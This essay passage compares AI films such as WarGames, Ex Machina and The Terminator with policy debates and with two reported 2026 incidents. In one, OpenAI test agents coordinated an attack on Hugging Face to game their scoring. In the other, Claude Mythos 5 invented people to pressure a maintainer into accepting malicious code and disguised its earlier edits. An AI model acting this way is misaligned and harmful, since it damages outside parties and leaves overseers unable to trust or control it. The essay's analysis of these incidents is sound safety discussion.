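Reagan's former colleagues and admirers disagree about how much else films changed. Weinberg says it is "just not true" that they shaped Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, because Reagan had formed those views long before. As a loyal aide, Weinberg has reason to protect the president's reputation, but he accepts that Reagan kept thinking about *WarGames*.

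### Biden and Mission: Impossible

The story about President Joe Biden is much weaker. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI, Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The villain is the Entity, a bodiless rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that "if he hadn't already been concerned", Biden would have found plenty more to worry about in the film.

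Reed's words imply that Biden was already concerned. The same report, as SHOOTonline published it, describes months of preparation for the order. Biden's science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned technology executives and campaigners. He had also seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard software clone a voice from three seconds of recording. These real experiences seem at least as likely to have worried him as the fictional Entity.

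The anecdote grew quickly. Two days after the order, another article in Fortune (2023) said that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign it. Later in November, the American Family Association, a conservative Christian organisation, published *Biden's AI policy is based on a movie* (2023). It quoted Denton, a Heritage Foundation researcher, who complained that leaders were making policy based on technology in "a mediocre Tom Cruise movie". Reed had offered the story as a light detail about a weekend, but critics were now using it as a reason to reject the policy.

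The Reagan case shows that a film can affect policy, because memos and meetings link the directive to his question. But one anecdote can't show how often this happens. Reagan watched films on most of his weekends at Camp David, and people don't tell stories about the ones that didn't lead to memos. The case also can't show what would have happened without the film. Somebody might have persuaded him to act on Ware's warning a year later.

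### "Science fiction" as a dismissal

Denton's remark and Melzer's slide both associate a policy with a film that people regard as entertainment, which makes the policy seem childish before anyone has discussed its content. The executive order required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Whether that was a good idea depends on what the tests can find and what they cost, regardless of which films Biden had watched.

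People who want action try to distance their warnings from the films by describing simpler technology. *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?* (Intagliata) quotes the AI professor Toby Walsh as saying of autonomous weapons, "We are not talking about Terminator". He describes much simpler technologies already in development. This makes the warning more believable to sceptics, but it may also suggest that anything like the Terminator is impossible, which Walsh's statement doesn't establish.

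Films can make a subject more respectable. Kirby told MEL Magazine that scientists who advised on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects from space threatening Earth, wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" around asteroid impacts. Politicians took the idea more seriously afterwards and held hearings on it. Films about killer robots seem to have had the opposite effect, making people take the subject less seriously.

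The difference may be that an asteroid in a film is fairly close to a real one, even if the rescue is absurd, while the Terminator is a time-travelling android, which opponents of a weapons ban can easily mock. *WarGames* was also closer to its real subject, since Vessey's staff could check whether outsiders could get into military computers and report back within a week. If so, an escape story with an android should be less useful to a campaigner than a film about software, even if both are equally frightening.

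### Do films come before research and laws?

A statistical study could in principle show whether films and policy are connected more generally. In *The Pygmalion effect in AI*, Mateo Sanguino (2025) counted research papers, films and laws to test whether cultural expectations steer the development of AI. The Pygmalion effect, named after a mythical sculptor whose statue came to life, is the psychological idea that expecting a result can help bring it about, as when a teacher's high hopes improve a pupil's work.

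In the first comparison, which covers the years from 1950, the number of AI films released each year statistically accounts for about 84% of the variation in the number of AI papers. But both numbers grew enormously, and any two things that grow together will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other. Mateo Sanguino does not claim that the correlation proves causation.

The second comparison uses a Granger test, which checks whether one series of numbers helps to predict another. For films and laws, it works like this:

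1. Predict the number of new AI laws each year from the number of laws in earlier years.
2. Add the number of films in those earlier years to the calculation.
3. See whether the prediction improves by more than chance would explain.

Mateo Sanguino applied the test to yearly counts of research, films and laws from 2017 to 2024. Mateo Sanguino reports that research predicted films and laws two years later, and that films predicted laws one and two years later, and concludes that films have a fairly quick and lasting influence on legislation.

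The published counts contradict that conclusion. The paper gives test statistics of 7.66 for films predicting laws after one year and 17.06 after two. Repeating the calculation with the same counts gives the same figures, but only for laws predicting films. For films predicting laws, it gives 0.18 and 2.58, neither of which is close to statistical significance. The mistake is easy to make because a widely used program for this test checks whether the second series entered predicts the first.

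The paper makes the same reversal with research and films. It reports that research predicts films, but the result is actually that films predict research, as its hypothesis requires. Eight years of data are far too few to establish this, however. A two-year lag leaves only six years to predict, and the calculation estimates five quantities from them, so it would fit almost any numbers well. The paper also uses a version of the test meant for large samples. Under the version that corrects for small samples, the probability that chance alone would produce a result this strong is about 0.28, and none of the four results that the paper calls significant passes the usual threshold of 0.05.

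The counts of laws are fragile too. There are only 18 laws in total, with one to five a year, so moving a single law to a different year could change the results. The paper dates an American executive order on AI safety, privacy and civil rights to 2021, although it cites a White House document from 2023.

Even a sound test would show only that one thing tends to come before another. The European Union proposed its AI law in 2021 and passed it in 2024, so a film released in 2023 came before the vote but can't have caused the proposal. The same breakthrough could prompt both a film and a law, and whichever was finished sooner would seem to predict the other. Mateo Sanguino accepts that the test does not prove true causation, but still suggests that films shape voters' views and voters then influence politicians.

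That explanation needs evidence about voters, and the paper has very little. Its only opinion data come from an open online poll by a Spanish newspaper, in which about 75% of 4,883 respondents thought the EU's law was necessary. The newspaper did not ask them what films they had watched. Researchers could learn more by searching the records of hearings and drafts for references to films, as historians can do for *WarGames*, and by checking whether any clause changed afterwards.

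## How the fictional escapes compare with real AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents twice attacked outsiders during tests. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. Neither case involved a robot, and both lack most of what makes Ava's escape in *Ex Machina* frightening. But they resemble it in some respects, so comparing them with it can show which parts of the fear match real events.

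### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. They broke into its systems, accessed private records and shared them with each other.

These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the actions and written reasoning of about 1,300 agents, almost all from 7 to 13 July. METR took no payment for the work, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

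Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They tried to get a passing score anyway and found a way to cheat within hours, but they expected the scoring to also check how they had got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have got a perfect score without attacking anyone.

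METR used an AI system to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their reasons for joining. The system classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents, with some agents in more than one category. The categories did not include hostility to people or a wish to be free.

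Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered the plan manipulative. No agent in the records alerted a human, and only three to six considered doing so.

The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less certain than the other findings. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI to search them. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the recorded activity. It accounted for roughly 5% of that activity, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). METR acknowledges that misleading analysis by the model would have been hard to detect.

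The attack faded after many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July. The investigators could not establish why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI reports that agents later compromised more of its own systems.

### The test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people. It had asked seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most they could do.

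In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of its security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

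Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. Faulty instructions do not fully explain the agent's conduct. In some runs they made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, but the agent also broke out of the task's limits in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines how far the model's alignment was at fault. A model is aligned if it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind that report, which recreated the test in simulation.

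Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This weakens the defense that the model believed it was playing a game. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

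Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping the incidents together. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas AISI had opened the connection on purpose. He says nobody was monitoring the agents in either case.

### Ava and the agents, feature by feature

| Feature | Ava | Hugging Face attack | AISI's test |
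|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Humanlike robot | None | None |
| Awareness of its situation | Accurate; she knows she is a captive and may lose her memories | Partly wrong; agents misjudged how the test worked | Partly wrong; Mythos 5 often took real people for simulated ones |
| Motive | To get out and survive | To pass the test, and sometimes to help other agents | To solve the challenge |
| Deception of people | Essential to the escape | Apparently rare; agents mostly tried to fool the automated scoring | Extensive in the worst case, but unsuccessful |
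| Number of agents | One, with help from Kyoko | About 700 | Mostly one, in a single sustained effort |
| Setting | A secret test in a private house | A company's test of its own models | A government test with internet access |
| Harm | One man dead, another locked in | A break-in and exposure of private data | No real-world harm found |

The setting of *Ex Machina* is surprisingly similar to that of the real incidents. Ava escapes during a test designed by Nathan, who thinks he is in control. OpenAI and AISI were also testing what their systems could do, and they learned more than they had planned. But Nathan wanted to know whether Ava could manipulate a person, while neither real test was supposed to affect anyone outside it.

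Ava's deception also has a real counterpart in the people Mythos 5 invented. Ava has several days and a human face to win Caleb over. Mythos 5 had only text and accounts, and its target could refuse without feeling that this would condemn anyone to death. The real attempt looked more like online fraud than seduction, but the film is right that a system can manipulate people to get past an obstacle.

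Ava acts for herself, while the agents in both incidents were trying to finish what people had asked them to do, by means that nobody had approved. To help the others, some of the OpenAI agents even ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs or make them fail. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

That word referred to losing any chance of completing the task, though it sounds like something from a robot film. Many volunteers also believed they had already spoiled their own scores, so they had little to lose. Still, a viewer who expects a dangerous AI to care most about its own survival would have misread these agents.

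How the agents compare with fictional robots on self-awareness depends on what the term means. The agents had some situational awareness, in that they knew they were in a test and planned around how they thought it worked. Their plans were dangerous partly because those beliefs were wrong. Ava, by contrast, understands her situation better than either of the men does. The incidents provide no evidence about whether the agents felt anything, and explaining what they did doesn't require settling that question.

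In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, even a person who worked on the investigation is surprised by the number of agents. This person had expected that the agents came from a single initial agent, or that the test was designed for groups, but they were separate agents that found each other. The networks and robot armies in films usually have one mind in charge, such as Skynet or VIKI. Some of the OpenAI agents acted as coordinators, but others chose their own work, argued or changed their minds.

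Escape means something different for an AI without a body. In *Ex Machina*, Ava leaves the house, and Nathan's locks can no longer hold her. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers while still running on OpenAI's systems, and they stopped when their runs ended.

This also makes the real incidents milder losses of control than the fictional escapes. The attack on Hugging Face was much harder to contain than the AISI incident, but people eventually stopped or shut out the agents in both cases, so both were probably "deviations" on the scale proposed by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues. The incidents show that AI systems can act against their operators' wishes for days before anyone stops them, but not that an AI system could seize power or survive a determined effort to switch it off.

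### The argument that the films mislead

Critics of robot films have several complaints, which fit together into one argument:

1. The films show dangerous AI with a humanlike body, consciousness and hostile intentions.
2. Real AI can be dangerous without any of these.
3. People who know AI from films therefore look for the wrong signs of danger.
4. The films also draw attention from harms that AI is already causing.
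5. So the films leave people worse at judging the risks.

Hermann (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* that science fiction writers make AI humanlike or autonomous, whatever its real limits, because they are writing drama for human audiences rather than assessing technology. Hermann thinks that taking these portrayals literally distorts people's idea of AI and distracts them from surveillance, discrimination and exploitation by the governments and companies that use it.

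The premise about what films show is only partly true. Most screen robots have humanlike bodies, but Skynet and HAL are dangerous without one. Hostility is less common than the premise implies. The androids in the 1973 *Westworld* start killing because of a malfunction, and most of the robot servants in the Iranian study were loyal. Consciousness is probably the most consistent part of the portrayal, since an audience needs a character whose wishes it can follow.

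The incidents of 2026 strongly support the premise about real danger. Someone watching for a resentful robot would have noticed nothing wrong, because the agents had no bodies and apparently bore no grudge against Hugging Face or the maintainer. Their feelings are irrelevant to explaining the incidents.

Consciousness may be the most distracting part of the fiction, because it turns a question about safety into one about the machine's inner life. *What ethical AI and robots could mean* argues that asking whether AI is conscious can obscure more than it reveals, since the question treats AI mainly as a version of a human being. In 2022, for example, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) describes how his claim set off a public debate about whether AI had come to life.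 The claim was also good publicity for Google's technology, which had apparently convinced one of the company's own engineers.

It is less clear that filmgoers look for the wrong signs. The American focus groups thought of *The Terminator* after hearing about the Hugging Face incident, even though it involved no robot. But a researcher had described the incident to them clearly, and they might not have noticed the same danger in a technical report about a failed test.

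### Whether the films crowd out present harms

Bory and colleagues divide stories about AI into two types. "Strong AI narratives" give machines humanlike or superhuman abilities, such as consciousness. "Weak AI narratives" deal with existing systems that do particular jobs, such as translating or recognising faces. Both types can appear in fiction and in factual writing. For example, Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022) is about a voice assistant and surveillance, while a news report may describe an ordinary chatbot as if it were a person.

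One concern is that strong narratives and the fear of losing control could push present harms out of political debate. These harms include biased systems, fake images and the use of artists' work without permission. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar concern. One said that the emergence of superhuman AI is easy to discuss because writers have told such vivid stories about it, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

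The policy documents that Bory and colleagues examine only partly support their worry. Speeches and early reports often describe AI in sweeping terms, and a draft European Parliament report suggested thinking of it as a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. But the rules usually cover existing systems. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, lists uses in areas such as education, public services and border control as high-risk. Grand stories may interest politicians in AI without determining what they write into law.

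In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with.

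This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of one danger reduces fear of another. It doesn't completely answer Bory and colleagues, who are concerned with political attention, because a parliament has limited days for hearings even if its members can worry about both biased hiring software and human extinction. The experiments also used headlines, and a film could hold people's attention for longer. But critics who say that robot films draw attention away from present harms still need to show that this happens, and the results of the best available test of a similar claim count against them.

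The incidents of 2026 also make it harder to treat loss of control as only a future danger. Bory and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all existing AI was limited to specific domains and that strong AI existed only in fiction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were existing systems, so by this classification a report about them is a weak narrative. Yet they communicated without permission, divided up work and broke into a company, which resembles the plot of a strong narrative. The case does not fit a division between realistic stories about present harms and speculative stories about control.

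### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

People who think AI is extremely dangerous also object to arguing from films. Yudkowsky, who played a captive AI in the games he ran, complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

He gives several reasons why this is a bad way to start. Storytellers have to entertain, so they may never show the most likely outcome. He quotes Bostrom's observation that films hardly ever show humanity going extinct suddenly and without a fight, because it would not be much fun to watch. A novelist also has to choose one outcome and fill in the details, so a story can't express uncertainty as a forecaster can by giving one outcome a 30% chance and another a 20% chance.

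Those details matter because each one makes the whole story less likely. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each of the seven features of Ava's escape in the table had a 50% chance of appearing in a real incident, independently of the others. The chance that all seven would appear together is:

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008, or less than 1%

Yudkowsky argues that most of the work of answering a question goes into finding the few possibilities worth considering. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking out one possibility from 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits. After 98 bits, only four possibilities remain, and two more bits are enough to choose among them. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is starting from a possibility chosen by a scriptwriter and has skipped nearly all of that work.

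He thinks people treat the *Terminator* films like history from some other planet. They talk as though building a very smart AI had already led to nuclear war once and might do so again. He doesn't think viewers mistake the films for prophecies, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the films.

The objection is right that Ava's escape is no evidence that a real AI would deceive its keeper, because Garland decided what she would do, but for the same reason the film is no evidence that deception won't happen. Someone who dismisses Mythos 5's invented identities because they sound like science fiction is also judging real AI by fiction. Whether the fear is justified depends on what real systems do and on arguments about what they might do next.

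The objection also applies more to the complete story than to its parts. An incident that shares only two or three features with *Ex Machina* can still be serious, and the AISI incident did share some. Since July 2026, people who want to discuss deception by AI have had a real example and no longer need to use Ava.

### Containment and the people around it

*Ex Machina* suggests that containing an AI depends on the people who design it, operate it and have access to it. A film can't prove this, but the real incidents support it. They involve different people and mistakes from those in the film.

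At OpenAI, the people who ran the tests made the mistakes. METR reports that agents were already exchanging messages before the attack, and that their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some of its tests, investigated, and moved to a new system, which erased the old messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the next day. Nathan similarly kept building robots without changing the conditions that made them want to escape, though his motives were much worse than those of OpenAI's researchers.

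In the AISI incident, people caused part of the problem and also stopped the worst of it. The institute had judged internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. General security monitoring raised the alarm, because nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran. Then a maintainer unconnected to the test refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

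*Ex Machina* has no character like the maintainer. Everyone who could stop Ava is deceived, overconfident or careless. Persuasion can fail, as it did with the maintainer, but someone who knew about containment only from the film might conclude that it always works. Still, one refusal is little evidence of how often people would resist a more capable system, or one that had a week to win their trust.

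### What researchers make of Ex Machina

Researchers have supported the film more as a starting point for discussion than as a forecast. Shanahan used it to start discussion. Horvitz cited the title as an example of losing control, but that doesn't show that he thought the plot was likely.

Yudkowsky had earlier argued that an AI could talk its way out of confinement, which indirectly supports the film's account of how the robot escapes. His objection to using fiction as evidence means nobody should cite Caleb's story as proof, but it doesn't weaken the argument itself.

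People who work on AI safety often complain that killer robots make the danger seem to lie in androids, when it would come from intelligence and badly chosen goals. They usually aim this complaint at *The Terminator*, but it applies to *Ex Machina* too. Even if Nathan had never given Ava legs, she might have persuaded Caleb to connect her to the internet, where she could have done far more damage than on foot in a city.

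Other scholars think judging *Ex Machina* as a portrayal of AI misses its subject. Hermann (2020), in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, reads it as a story about suppression and deception in a male-dominated world. Elephant in the Lab's *AI, science fiction and the need for a human-centric approach* draws on Hermann's work to interpret Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix* as metaphors for inhumane institutions and ideologies. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that literal readings of fiction are doing damage and that the idea of AI as an existential risk has origins in fiction.

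These readings explain much about why the films were made, and Garland would probably agree with some of them. But a metaphor for one danger can also resemble another. The idea that machines might deceive their makers may have begun in fiction, but Mythos 5 did try to deceive a real maintainer, and AISI had to inform the people the model had contacted.
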